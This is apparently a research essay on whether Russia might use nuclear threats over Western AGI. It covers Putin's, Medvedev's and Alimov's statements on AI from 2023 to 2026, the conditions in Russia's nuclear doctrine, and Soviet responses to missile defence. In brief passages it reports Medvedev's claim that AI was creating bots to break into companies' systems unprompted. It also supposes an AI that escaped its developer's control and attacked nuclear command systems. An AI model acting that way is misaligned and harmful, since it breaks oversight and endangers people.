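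At the AI Journey conference in November 2023, Putin complained about what he saw as an already existing Western monopoly. He said that Western search engines and generative models were often biased and sometimes ignored or "cancelled" Russian culture, according to The Moscow Times (2023). Newsday (2023) reported that he also said an AI built to Western standards "could be xenophobic". He proposed a more ambitious national strategy, with more money for supercomputers and education.

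GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"* summarised the speech as a warning that the West should not be allowed to develop a monopoly. In the fuller of the two passages it quotes, Putin objected to the dominance of foreign technology "in Russia". He could end that dominance by replacing American products at home, without stopping OpenAI from training new models. But Russia was in a poor position to replace them. GZERO Media cites a Stanford count in which the United States had produced 16 significant machine-learning systems, Britain eight, China three and Russia one.

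A year later, at the Valdai Discussion Club, an annual meeting of foreign-policy specialists, Putin said that AI was "impossible to ban" and that Russia had to develop a sovereign version based on its own algorithms and laws. The education ministry then quickly added his remarks to a patriotic lesson for pupils in grades 8 to 11. Meduza (2024), citing the Russian outlet Agentstvo, reported that the government had never before changed the course materials mid-semester because of a presidential speech.

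Putin made his fullest argument against dependence on foreign AI at the AI Journey conference in November 2025. He said language models spread information and can shape the worldview of entire countries, according to TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies*. He called independence from foreign systems a matter of state, technological and "value" sovereignty, and wanted Russian specialists to train and control the country's models at every stage. *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force* (Bryanski, 2025) reported that Putin also wanted a national body to coordinate the work.

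Much of the speech was about electricity. Nuclear Engineering International (2025) reported that Russia planned to build 38 nuclear power units in less than two decades and to mass-produce small nuclear plants, some of which could supply data centres. When Putin presented nuclear technology as Russia's advantage in AI, he was talking about reactors, which he offered to sell to foreign partners together with data centres.

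Commentators in the state media have been more alarmed than Putin was. Two days after his speech, a columnist for the state news agency RIA Novosti argued in *Выхода нет* (2025) that the American government's AI Action Plan had opened a new cold war, with potentially deeper and more serious consequences than the last. The columnist thought the United States meant to monopolise AI and cut off Russia and China. Since the last Cold War was a nuclear standoff, this comes close to calling AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. But it is a commentator's opinion, and Putin's speech was mainly a plan for Russian AI models and power stations.

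### Putin's warnings in April and October 2026

At a Kremlin meeting on AI on 10 April 2026, Putin said that Russia's sovereignty depended on its ability to match the pace of global change. Life.ru quoted him as saying that, "without any exaggeration", the existence of the Russian state would also depend on it in the near future. He thought AI, digital platforms and autonomous systems were reshaping the economy, defence and daily life.

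In that sentence Putin was warning about Russia's own slowness, and his remedies were all domestic. Novosti's *PUTINOVA PORUKA* lists a national plan to introduce AI, its use in every field by 2030 and regulation that speeds up development. Putin also wanted AI linked more closely to national defence and Russian models developed without foreign software libraries, according to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026). Someone could still use his warning to justify nuclear threats. Russia's published nuclear policy also refers to threats to the country's sovereignty, and a leader who expects his state to disappear if it falls behind has a reason to take enormous risks.

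Putin returned to the subject at Valdai on 1 October. He said experts increasingly feared that someone could use AI to make everyone alike, through algorithms designed to do so. RTVI reported that he called this "digital totalitarianism" and predicted that it would be as much of a dead end as the totalitarian societies of the past. He did not say who that "someone" was, although a Russian audience would probably have thought of the West. *Путин предупредил об опасности цифрового тоталитаризма* (2026), in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, reports that he conceded technical progress could not be stopped. He asked how countries could protect their security and identity without cutting themselves off from it.

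Putin gave a more concrete warning about military AI, using the example of Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. In September 1983 Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the system reported that the United States had launched five ballistic missiles. He suspected a malfunction and correctly treated the report as a false alarm. According to 72news.ru, which cites the Kremlin's website, Putin said that any algorithm would have taken the signal as clear grounds for launching Soviet missiles before the American ones landed. He said things could have gone very differently with an AI in Petrov's place.

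The example is a good argument for keeping people in charge of nuclear decisions, though Putin overstated it. Petrov later said he had expected a real American first strike to involve far more than five missiles. A programmer could have written that rule into an algorithm, but it is harder to foresee every situation in which a machine would need such a rule. Petrov was able to respond to his situation without anyone having foreseen it.

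The false alarm came from a Soviet computer, so the story is a warning about how any nuclear power, Russia as much as the United States, might use AI in its own forces. It gives no reason to attack a company that trains language models. Putin called the limits on AI in security a question of humanity's survival, but he did not say what those limits should be or how anyone would verify them. He also thought it was time to revisit the international law of war.

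A declared limit on particular military uses of AI is the form of nuclear leverage that would best fit these remarks. Putin attached no threat to the remarks, though he was not avoiding nuclear threats that day. At the same meeting, he warned that an attack on Kaliningrad would raise the question of using every weapon Russia has.

### Medvedev on accidents and American ambition

Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, has made some of the bluntest nuclear threats of the war in Ukraine. If any senior official threatened a Western AI company, he would be a likely candidate. He wrote or spoke about AI at least three times in 2026 and seems to have worried mainly about accidents.

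Medvedev came closest to describing a rival's decisive advantage in a March article for the magazine *Ekspert*. He argued that the White House was counting on AI to make the American economy more competitive and to pull ahead of other countries technologically, according to Mail.ru's *Медведев заявил, что Трамп хочет добиться MAGA через ИИ*. He joked that Trump would then achieve the MAGA goal written on his cap. He did not propose that Russia stop the United States from pulling ahead. Much of the article covered other risks, including unemployment, deepfakes and an AI getting out of control while running a nuclear power station, according to Nakanune.ru's *Медведев: ИИ подрывает доверие к властям*. He admitted that he had deliberately painted a dark picture.

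In August Medvedev told a media festival that AI had already begun joining forces with "possible partners" and creating bots to break into companies' systems without being told to. RIA Novosti's *Медведев предупредил о рисках утраты контроля над ИИ* (2026) also links to a separate report that he had said Western AI companies were hostile to Russia.

On 14 September he published a post called "About AI and the end of the world". According to Lenta.ru, he wrote that fears of AI were justified but that the prospect of it destroying humanity was hazy. He was more worried that an AI system running a factory or a transport hub would cause a disaster, such as an aircraft collision or the destruction of a nuclear power station. He accused AI developers who warn of extinction of being disingenuous, saying they really feared the lawsuits that would follow an accident.

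Medvedev thought the obvious solution was for countries to agree on common principles for regulating AI, but he did not expect this to happen because of "the greed of corporations" and human passions, according to *Медведев назвал туманной перспективу гибели человечества от ИИ* in the newspaper Argumenty i Fakty. He concluded that humanity could only hope AI would take pity on its parents. The post is sarcastic, so it is weak evidence of Russian policy. Still, he made this joke right after arguing that negotiation would fail, when it would have been natural to suggest force.

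### "Super intelligence" and Russia's position at the UN

On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would start saying "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" gave the false impression that the technology was not real. He later said his administration would consider anyone who kept using the old term an enemy, according to Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

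On 12 October, Alimov objected to the new term, which was a name for AI in general. He called it a departure from the principle that AI should serve people and leave them in control of important decisions. He also connected it with an American effort to secure technological dominance, which he said was concentrating technology and resources in a few countries and corporations. In this objection he was not protesting against building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, and he did not ask the United States to stop any particular project.

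He also set out the positions Russia promotes at the UN. It wants access to AI technology without discrimination, a smaller digital divide, and resistance to sanctions and what he called "technological colonialism". It also favours cooperation on safe AI and open-source models, and wants developers to obey the laws of each country where they operate, the business news agency Prime reported in *Москва озабочена переименованием США понятия "суперинтеллект"* (2026). At Valdai, Putin complained that the UN was much less democratic in practice than its founders had intended, and called for reform to give Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East a larger role.

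These are the demands of a country that wants more access to AI. Russia would benefit directly from an end to chip sanctions and a steady supply of open models, and halting AI development would bring neither. Alimov's principles of sovereign equality and non-interference would also rule out forcing the United States to close a data centre, although Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows that it may not abide by them. His list overlaps with what Russia might use its nuclear status to seek, such as access or a seat in negotiations, but many countries without nuclear weapons make similar demands at the UN, so the list is not evidence that Russia is using its arsenal this way.

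### The reversal of November 2026

At AI Journey on 26 November 2026, Putin brought up his 2017 remark himself and withdrew it. He said the situation had changed dramatically and that owning even the latest generation of AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority or lasting development. To lead, a country also had to reorganise its management, industry and public services so that people and autonomous systems worked well together, according to Pravda.ru (2026). He proposed extending Russia's national AI strategy to 2036 and deciding what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) may not do without human supervision. He also wanted liability insurance for their mistakes.

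Putin also warned in the speech that a foreign supplier could press a "button" and stop everything from working, or secretly use its software for its own purposes. He said Russia had already experienced something similar when its "partners simply left". In his view, a model trained on foreign values would quietly pass them on to millions of users. AI could do harm in the military sphere, he said, and specialists were calling October 2026 a "black October" because of the surge in cyberattacks using AI, TASS reported. He proposed Russian models and better protection for the state, companies and critical infrastructure.

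Putin may really have changed his mind about who benefits from AI. In 2017 it was reasonable to think the winner would keep the technology to itself. By 2026 Russian companies were downloading capable Chinese models for free, and Putin told the conference that AI was becoming a public good that was "pointless and impossible to monopolize", which directly revises his earlier worry. The change was also more gradual than the headlines suggested, because the year before he had asked for a plan to spread generative AI through every key industry by 2030.

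Putin may also have played down the AI race because Russia was poorly placed to win it. In the same speech, he complained about the cost of advanced models and doubted that they would be profitable. A month earlier, Ukrainian drones had hit Sber and Yandex data centres, and in July Peskov had conceded that Russian models could not compete with the best American ones.

*Путин се отказа от прогнозата си от 2017 г* (2026), on the Bulgarian site Pogled.info, calls the statement both a sober view of the market and a forced manoeuvre by a country with limited means of making advanced chips. It says the truth is probably somewhere in between. Its case for the sober view is partly wrong. It claims that the leading American, Chinese and Russian systems are only a few per cent apart on specialised tests, but there are hardly any independent results for Russian models.

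Weakness probably explains why Putin spoke when he did, but he could still believe what he said. The April warning about the state's existence does not contradict it, since a country can keep pace by using AI widely without owning the best model. His spending plans are a better guide to his views. He said that Russia was betting on its own foundation models and would keep developing them, though it could save a great deal of money by relying on Chinese ones. He still seems to care about advanced models, and to want ones good enough to keep Russia from depending on anyone, whether or not they match the American ones.

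If Putin has changed his mind, people who expect Russian nuclear threats over AGI can no longer cite his 2017 line as evidence. If he was covering for weakness, he may still hold the old fear in private. In both cases the speech would make a nuclear threat over AGI harder to believe, because Putin would have to convince Washington that he considered American AGI a catastrophe for Russia, and he has just told the world that having the newest AI guarantees very little. He could take that back as easily as he took back the 2017 line, though. He was also talking about the AI that exists now, and a system that could replace most researchers and engineers might change his view.

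### The dangers that officials name

Some of these statements appear more than once in the table because they mention several dangers. Medvedev's fear of accidents needs its own row.

| Danger | Who named it | Remedy proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on foreign AI | Putin in November 2023, 2025 and 2026 | Russian models, data centres and power stations |
| Foreign values and censorship | Putin in November 2023, 2025 and 2026, and at Valdai in October 2026 | Russian models trained on Russian data |
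| Cyberattack | Putin in November 2026 | Protection for the state, companies and infrastructure |
| Military use | Putin in October and November 2026 | Limits on AI in security, which he did not specify |
| A rival's decisive advantage | Putin in 2017, Medvedev in March 2026, Alimov in October 2026 | Sharing (Putin), equal access (Alimov), none (Medvedev) |
| Accidents and loss of control | Medvedev in March, August and September 2026 | An agreement between countries, which he did not expect |

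In April 2026, Putin warned that Russia could fall behind. This is close to fearing a rival's advantage, but he did not name a rival, so the warning is hard to classify.

When Putin talks about Western AI, he most often raises dependence and foreign values. Russia can deal with both at home. It can keep ChatGPT out of Russian schools and ministries without stopping OpenAI. Only the fear that a rival would gain a decisive advantage would give Russia a strong reason to stop a foreign AGI programme, and Putin has moved away from that fear since 2017.

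A few of his phrases could still be read as warnings to foreign developers. The strongest comes from the November 2026 speech, in which he said that Russia must never allow anyone to use new technologies against its interests. He was talking about software that foreigners could switch off or use covertly, and he proposed sovereign AI as the remedy, so "never allow" sounds like a threat only out of context. He also objected to the hostile use of AI, which is a much narrower complaint than objecting to its development.

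Putin has also said repeatedly that nobody can stop AI. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in 2026 he was partly arguing against excessive restrictions inside Russia. He could also believe both that AI as a whole is unstoppable and that a well-aimed attack would slow one American laboratory.

Moscow's recent diplomacy doesn't suggest that it is preparing such a demand. Putin met Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at the three leaders' first summit. In his opening remarks he talked about Ukraine and international security and said the discussions would touch on food and energy, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold historic trilateral talks* (2026). The talks were private, so he may have raised AI in them. A week later his envoy Dmitriev claimed that Chinese and "even American colleagues" were interested in joint projects with Russia, including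 data centres, Defence24 reported. Dmitriev may have exaggerated that interest, since his job is to attract investment, but a government that wants American partners for data centres has a reason not to threaten American facilities.

### Why public statements are weak evidence of private belief

Putin gives many of his speeches on AI at AI Journey, a conference run by Sber, which sells AI. Before speaking there in December 2024, he toured the GigaChat stand with Sber's head, Gref, according to the Kremlin's own account, *AI Journey international conference* (President of Russia, 2024). A speech about the dangers of foreign models and the need for Russian ones serves Sber's interests and helps justify spending and a protected domestic market. Putin may believe what he says, but he would have reasons to give the same speech even if he didn't.

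Officials also face few consequences for saying something untrue or extreme about AI. Medvedev admitted to exaggerating, and Putin dropped his best-known claim about AI without any visible repercussions. Other governments would learn more from seeing Russia build power stations or move warheads out of storage, because these actions are expensive and hard to fake.

English translations also differ on Putin's sentence about never allowing anyone to use technology against Russia. In TASS's version, "anyone" includes Russians themselves. Sputnik's version is so garbled that it is hard to tell whom he meant. An analyst who based a theory of Russian intentions on the exact wording would be relying partly on the translator's choices.

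Silence is also hard to interpret, because Russia would gain nothing by announcing a plan to hack or sabotage an American data centre. Its officials might make the same speeches about sovereignty whether or not it had such a plan. Other influential officials may also see AI quite differently from Putin, Medvedev and Alimov. They include Belousov and Gerasimov, who are thought to hold the other two nuclear briefcases, and senior security figures such as Sergei Shoigu and Nikolai Patrushev.

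The public record is better evidence about threats than about beliefs. Putin can fear American AGI without telling anyone, but he cannot use that fear as leverage without at least hinting at it to Washington. The lack of a public threat is therefore fairly good evidence that Russia was not openly using nuclear leverage over AGI as of late November 2026. It is much weaker evidence against private warnings, which might stay secret until either government chose to reveal them.

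## What Russia's nuclear doctrine would allow

Russia's current public statement of when it might use nuclear weapons is the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), which Putin signed on 19 November 2024. It does not mention AI or cyberattacks. An American company would not meet any of its conditions for nuclear use just by training an AGI. However, an AI-run attack that disabled Russia's nuclear command system would fit the wording of one condition almost exactly.

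Putin can change the Fundamentals by decree, but he does not seem to have done so since 2024. On 23 November 2026 Medvedev published an article on sovereignty and nuclear weapons in the *Moscow Journal of International Law*. In the excerpts Kommersant printed, he quotes the conditions from the 2024 decree and calls it the version in force.

Russia first published a document devoted to its nuclear deterrence policy in June 2020. According to Oliker (2020), in *New Document Consolidates Russia's Nuclear Policy in One Place*, earlier versions were secret, and analysts had to piece the policy together from other texts. Sokov (2020), in *Russia Clarifies Its Nuclear Deterrence Policy*, thought the document mostly clarified a policy that had been consistent for two decades.

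### The list of dangers

Paragraph 15 lists ten military dangers that Russia uses nuclear deterrence to counter. Four of them concern weapons:

- an adversary's nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- its missile defences, shorter-range missiles, precise conventional weapons, combat drones and directed-energy weapons such as lasers
- missile defences, anti-satellite weapons and strike weapons in space
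- the uncontrolled spread of weapons of mass destruction

Another four concern what other countries do near Russia: building up forces that include nuclear delivery systems, placing nuclear weapons in non-nuclear countries, expanding alliances towards Russia's borders, and holding large military exercises. The remaining two are attempts to cut off part of Russian territory and attacks on hazardous facilities that could cause an environmental or social disaster.

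None of these dangers is enough for Russia to use a nuclear weapon, but the list matters for nuclear leverage because the doctrine gives Russia much more room to threaten than to attack. The Fundamentals define deterrence policy broadly, as political, military, diplomatic, economic and information measures that rely on nuclear forces, and Russia practises it continuously in peacetime. It can therefore respond to a listed danger with warnings, exercises or deployments long before it would consider an attack. Under paragraph 21, the president may also tell other governments that Russia is ready to use nuclear weapons, and the paragraph does not require him to wait until one of the conditions for use is met.

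### The five conditions for nuclear use

The 2020 version had four conditions for nuclear use, as The Moscow Times (2020) reported at the time. The 2024 version has five.

| Condition | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile launch | Reliable information that missiles are attacking Russia or its allies | Unchanged |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Their use against Russia or its allies | Also covers Russian forces and facilities abroad |
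| Interference with retaliation | Action against critical state or military sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response | Essentially unchanged |
| Conventional attack | An attack on Russia that threatens "the very existence of the state" | An attack on Russia or Belarus that creates a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity |
| Massed air attack | No such condition | Reliable information that large numbers of aircraft, missiles or drones have taken off and crossed the Russian border |

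The 2024 wording on conventional attacks lowers the threshold considerably. Kacprzyk (2024) points out in *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* that since 2010 Russia had reserved nuclear use in a conventional war for threats to the state's existence. A country can lose a province, and with it some of its territorial integrity, without any risk to its existence. But Russia's military doctrine of 2000 set a condition at least as loose as a critical threat to sovereignty. It allowed nuclear use against conventional attacks in "situations critical to the national security of the Russian Federation", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Releases Nuclear Deterrence Policy*.

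The new condition on air attacks covers aircraft, missiles and drones whether or not they carry nuclear weapons. The Fundamentals do not define how many drones make a launch "massive". Other terms are just as unclear. Kristensen and colleagues ask whether Russia's "territories" include the parts of Ukraine it has annexed, and which countries besides Belarus count as allies.

Under the 2024 version, Russia also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state "with the participation or support of a nuclear state" as an attack by both. The obvious example is Ukraine with American, British or French help. This rule widens the set of countries that Russia might retaliate against, but the attack would still have to meet one of the five conditions for nuclear use.

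This rule could apply to AI as written. If Ukraine used an American model to plan strikes on Russia, Moscow could call that American support. Ukraine's drone attacks on Sber and Yandex data centres in October 2026 may count as joint attacks if Western countries helped with them. But damage to two companies' data centres is hard to describe as a critical threat to Russia's sovereignty.

In 2024, Russia also dropped compliance with arms control obligations from its principles of nuclear deterrence. TASS (2020) reported that the 2020 version included it.

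### An American laboratory trains an AGI and does nothing else

None of the five conditions covers training a model on American computers, because each requires a launch, an attack or some action against Russia. The company's hope of making the United States far more powerful would not change that.

Moscow could try to bring AGI under the doctrine's conditions for nuclear use by calling it a weapon of mass destruction, a term the Fundamentals do not define. That label would be hard to justify for a system that had harmed nobody. It would also not be enough, because Russia's condition for nuclear retaliation is the use of such weapons, and paragraph 15 lists an adversary's possession of them only as a danger.

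It would be easier to add AGI to the list of dangers. The Fundamentals call the ten items the "main" dangers, so Russia could claim that AGI was already an unlisted one. Putin could also add it by decree. Other governments might well see an amendment coming, though he would not have to give as much notice as he did last time. He described the last set of changes to his Security Council on 25 September 2024, eight weeks before he signed them. They followed a yearlong analysis by a group from several ministries, according to *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy* (Liang and Mutalov, 2024).

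### The AGI goes into missile defence or the tracking of Russian missiles

The doctrine lists an adversary's missile defences, whether on the ground or in space, among the dangers that Russia says it uses nuclear deterrence to counter. An AGI that ran those defences would be part of them, so the doctrine would need almost no stretching to cover it. Software that finds mobile launchers in satellite images is a little harder to fit in, because it is not a weapon. But it would make the precise conventional weapons on the list much more dangerous, and Russia could reasonably object to the two together.

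Moscow could therefore cite its doctrine if it issued nuclear warnings about such a system, but it would have much more trouble justifying an attack. The closest condition, on interference with retaliation, covers an adversary's actions against Russian facilities. Watching a launcher by satellite does not disable it. Missile defences would interfere with retaliation more directly, but only by shooting down missiles Russia had already fired, so building them does not affect a Russian facility.

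Russia could argue that a system able to find every launcher amounts to an attack on its ability to retaliate, even if no one has fired. Even if AGI could do this, Moscow would have to ignore the difference between being able to destroy something and acting against it. The Fundamentals make that distinction by listing the possession of weapons among the dangers and their use among the conditions for nuclear use.

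### An AI-run cyberattack disables Russian nuclear command systems

Paragraph 19(c), the condition on interference with retaliation, fits this situation very closely. In the Foreign Ministry's English version, it covers "actions by an adversary affecting elements of critically important state or military infrastructure" if disabling that infrastructure "would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". Command posts, the communication links that carry launch orders and probably early-warning radars would qualify.

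The wording of paragraph 19(c) covers a cyberattack, whether a person or an AI carries it out. The Russia Maritime Studies Institute's *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), a translation from the US Naval War College, has "a strike" where the ministry has "actions", so a reader of the American version might think of missiles and bombs. The Russian word, *vozdeystviye*, means acting on something or having an effect on it, and it fits malicious software as well as a missile. Unlike the condition on conventional attacks, paragraph 19(c) doesn't specify a type of weapon.

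The condition may cover attacks that fail. Both the Russian text and the ministry's translation refer to what would happen if the facility were disabled, without requiring that the attack disable it. On a literal reading, hackers who got into a launch communication network and broke nothing would have met the condition. Russia is very unlikely to apply it that way, since American and Russian intelligence services presumably probe each other's military networks all the time. But an intrusion for spying can look the same as preparation for an attack, and the wording lets Moscow treat it as an attack.

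In another respect the Russian text is stricter than either translation. The loss of the facility has to lead to a *sryv* of the nuclear response, a word closer to "breakdown" than "disruption". Losing one of several command posts might not be enough, because Russia has backups such as the Yurya missiles. An attack on the whole command network at once clearly would be, and that is the kind of attack people fear most from an advanced AI.

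Russia also hasn't committed to being sure who was responsible. The conditions on missile launches and massed air attacks both require "reliable" data, but paragraph 19(c) does not. This is worrying because the source of a cyberattack is often much harder to identify than that of a missile. An equipment failure during a crisis could also look like sabotage, and Putin's story about Petrov shows that Soviet warning systems could be badly wrong.

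The doctrine is less clear about an AI attack that no government ordered. The Fundamentals define a potential adversary as a state or a military coalition, which excludes an American company or an AI system that had escaped its developer's control. To invoke the doctrine, Russia would have to hold the United States responsible for the attack. It could easily do so in practice, because it would have little reason to believe an American claim that nobody had ordered the attack.

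Russia could therefore threaten nuclear retaliation for an AI-directed attack on its command system just by quoting its existing doctrine.

### Russia's economy and influence collapse because others have AGI

Russia's sovereignty might suffer more than it would from a limited invasion if AGI made American and Chinese companies so productive that nobody wanted Russian exports, Russia's neighbours turned to other countries and the government could no longer pay its army. Putin said in April 2026 that the existence of the Russian state would depend on keeping up with the pace of change, so he could describe such a collapse in the doctrine's language.

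But the condition on conventional attacks requires aggression with conventional weapons as well as a critical threat to sovereignty. Economic competition involves neither aggression nor conventional weapons, so Moscow would have to delete most of the condition to make it apply. Even the loose wording of the 2000 doctrine was about responding to attacks.

The list of dangers does not help much either. It includes social disasters only if they follow an attack on a hazardous facility. It also includes the isolation of part of Russia's territory, which might cover a blockade of Kaliningrad, a region with no land border with the rest of Russia, but would not cover a loss of customers.

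Decline is one of the situations in which Russia's doctrine least supports a nuclear threat. This counts against the idea that Russia would use its arsenal as leverage over AGI, because the usual argument for that idea is that Russia would fear decline.

### Medvedev's argument for striking first

Medvedev reads the Fundamentals much more broadly in his November 2026 article. He concedes that they do not directly provide for preventive nuclear use, but argues that they "effectively provide for" a pre-emptive strike if the state's existence is under threat or Russia has suffered unacceptable damage, in the wording of TASS's *Medvedev cites grounds for Russia's preemptive nuclear strike*. He adds that Western deliveries of nuclear weapons to Ukraine could force Russia to act first.

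If Russia accepted this reading, it could attack over a future danger, and AGI might be one. But Medvedev's argument depends on combining separate parts of the Fundamentals. He takes the massed air attack from the conditions for use, adds the environmental and social disasters from the list of dangers, and treats the result as grounds for a first strike. The threat to the state's existence comes from the 2020 version, which Putin replaced in 2024. The current text uses the phrase "unacceptable damage" only once, to mean the damage that Russia must be able to inflict on an adversary.

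Vedomosti reports that he made the claim about preventive strikes in a footnote, which would be an odd place to announce a new policy. The article is about Ukraine, Iran and the spread of nuclear weapons, and the published extracts and summaries do not mention AI.

Medvedev's legal arguments could also be used either to rule out an attack over AGI or to justify one. He calls the American and Israeli attack on Iran of 28 February 2026 unlawful. In his view, a country may use force in self-defence only in response to an armed attack, the response must be necessary and proportionate, and these limits still protect a country that has broken its nuclear commitments. By that standard, Russia could not lawfully bomb a company for developing AGI. But in the same article he defends the invasion of Ukraine as a preventive measure, partly because Ukraine had set out to join NATO. A government that calls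 a neighbour's plan to join an alliance a direct threat of war could say the same of an American AGI programme.

### How far the Fundamentals bind Putin

The Fundamentals bind every federal body, but the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The five conditions "enable the possibility" of nuclear use, so he may decide not to act when one applies. He could also order an attack when none applies, and a Russian court would be very unlikely to stop him.

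If Medvedev is right that Russia's adversaries have already met the conditions for nuclear use, those conditions are a poor guide to when Russia would attack. His article claims that the president is "not only entitled but obliged" to use nuclear weapons if the listed scenarios occur. It also says that Ukraine and its Western supporters have already, in a formal sense, created situations in which Russia allows a nuclear strike, yet Russia has not carried one out. Medvedev explains that the president weighs all the circumstances and whether the response would be proportionate, and that the war has not yet made nuclear use directly necessary.

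The document is also deliberately vague. One of its principles is to keep an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of any nuclear use. In an analysis of the 2020 text, the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, attributes this vagueness to a dilemma: a country does not want to tell its adversaries which attacks they can get away with, but if it claims to deter too much, they will stop believing it. A nuclear threat against anyone who trained an AGI would be claiming too much, so Russia has reason to leave it out of its doctrine even if its leaders are afraid of AGI.

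Russia's war plans are secret. Johnson, who wrote a critical study of the 2020 doctrine, says it "defies belief" that Russia would publish its real guidance for using nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service does not know how the Russian military will turn the 2024 changes into plans, and Kristensen and colleagues are unsure whether the military has changed its plans at all.

Many analysts read the document mainly as a message to NATO. In *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) called the 2024 revision another attempt to intimidate NATO countries into giving Ukraine less support, and did not think it made nuclear use in that war more likely. The Jamestown Foundation, in *Russia Updates Nuclear Doctrine, Lowering Threshold for Use of Nuclear Weapons*, also saw a strategy of spreading fear, but took the change more seriously, as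 a move towards "offensive nuclear deterrence". Medvedev accepts that the doctrine serves largely as a signal, because it shows an adversary the likely consequences of crossing Russia's red lines.

If the Fundamentals are a signal, Russia's additions to them suggest which nuclear threats it wanted to make. In 2024 its leaders were worried about Western long-range missiles in Ukraine, and they added massed air attacks and the rule on joint attacks. They added nothing about AI, although they had been complaining about Western AI for at least a year. This is reasonable evidence that they did not want to make nuclear threats over AI in November 2024. It is weaker evidence about late 2026 because AI has advanced a great deal since 2024, though Putin has had two years to amend the text.

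### The dispute over "escalate to de-escalate"

Some Western analysts think Russia's real threshold is lower than the five conditions suggest. In their view, if Russia were losing a regional war, or wanted to keep what it had won, it would use one or a few nuclear weapons early to frighten the other side into stopping. They call this strategy "escalate to de-escalate".

Their main evidence in the Fundamentals is paragraph 4, which says that if a war breaks out, Russia's deterrence policy should prevent escalation and end the fighting "on terms acceptable to the Russian Federation". Russia's forces would suit such a strategy, since they include a large stock of non-strategic warheads and many missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. According to the Congressional Research Service, Western studies of Russian military writings describe several "ladders" of steps that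 Russia could take with these missiles to deter an enemy or manage escalation. Some non-governmental sources also think Russian operational plans may include limited nuclear use.

Sceptics answer that paragraph 4 describes a goal and does not mention a nuclear strike. They argue that Russia could try to end a war on acceptable terms by threatening to use nuclear weapons, or by using conventional missiles. Sinovets, writing on the 2020 version for PONARS Eurasia, an academic network, notes that the text as a whole presents nuclear weapons only as a deterrent and that Russia and the West interpret the idea of escalating to de-escalate differently. The Fundamentals also describe nuclear use as an "extreme and compelled measure", though a government planning early use would have good reason to write the same thing.

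The behaviour of Russia's hawks gives the sceptics some support. Several Russian experts have publicly called for limited nuclear strikes and a change in declared policy, because they thought Russia's threats had failed to stop Western aid to Ukraine. They would have had less reason to do so if they believed Russia already planned early limited use. The US Defense Intelligence Agency judged in 2025 that Russia was very unlikely to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine unless its leaders saw an existential threat to the regime. Those who expect early use can reply that Russia has not been fighting NATO directly, and that a war with a stronger enemy would be a much better test.

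Russia very probably has plans for limited nuclear strikes, as one would expect given its many short-range nuclear weapons. The evidence that it would carry them out early in a war is much weaker. Military writings show which options officers have considered, but Putin might reject all of them.

Even the most alarming version of this strategy concerns a war that has already begun, so it would give Russia no reason to attack a company in peacetime. The strategy would matter more if Russia had already bombed an American data centre with conventional missiles. Russia might then threaten a limited nuclear strike to end the fighting before the United States could retaliate, and it could cite paragraph 4 in support. But Russia's own attack would have started the war, and nothing in the Fundamentals would have justified that attack as a response to AGI.

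## Earlier threats against a rival's technology: the case of missile defence

Missile defence is the closest precedent for a Russian dispute with the United States over AGI. Moscow was behind in this technology too, and feared it could leave Russia unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The Soviet Union responded to President Reagan's 1983 missile defence programme with research, bargaining and plans for cheap countermeasures. From 2007, Russia threatened smaller countries that agreed to take part in an American system. It mentioned nuclear weapons in at least two of these warnings, but has never attacked any of the countries for taking part.

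### What Soviet leaders feared from Star Wars

On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced research into ways of intercepting ballistic missiles before they reached American soil. The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), better known as Star Wars. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs the Soviet response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry.

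Soviet leaders accused the United States of trying to take away their ability to retaliate. Even an imperfect missile defence worried them, because if the United States struck first and destroyed most Soviet missiles, a defence too weak to stop the whole arsenal might still stop the few that survived. American intelligence analysts reasoned in much the same way about Soviet defences. Washington was also modernising its strategic forces and preparing to put missiles in Europe that could, in theory, hit Soviet territory at very short notice. To Moscow this all looked like one coordinated effort to overturn the nuclear balance.

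Soviet scientists were calmer. Soon after Reagan's speech, the Soviet government set up a commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to study lasers and other directed-energy weapons. It concluded that even prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. The Soviet Union had already learned how hard the problem was from its own missile-defence laser programme, Terra-3, which it ended in 1978 after the lasers proved unable to destroy warheads.

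The Soviet defence industry still saw an opportunity in SDI. In July 1985 it won approval for two large research programmes, one on ground-based defences and one on weapons in space, meant to provide the technical basis for a layered defence by 1995. Most of the projects were older than SDI. Some political and military leaders thought such defences would make nuclear war more likely, but at that point had no alternative to offer.

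### Why Moscow bargained

At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered far-reaching concessions on offensive weapons, but withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. This was a mild form of nuclear leverage, since the Soviet Union was only threatening to keep weapons it already had. Podvig thinks the Soviet government was prepared to postpone reductions until Washington reconsidered.

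Two days after the summit, the Politburo asked the military and the defence industry for ways to defeat a layered American defence. The proposals they presented in July 1987 mostly used proven technology. Engineers could shorten the time a missile's engines burned, make the missile rotate so that a laser could not keep heating one spot, or add decoys. They also studied fitting the heavy SS-18 with eight separate second stages, which would give the defence eight targets instead of one early in the flight.

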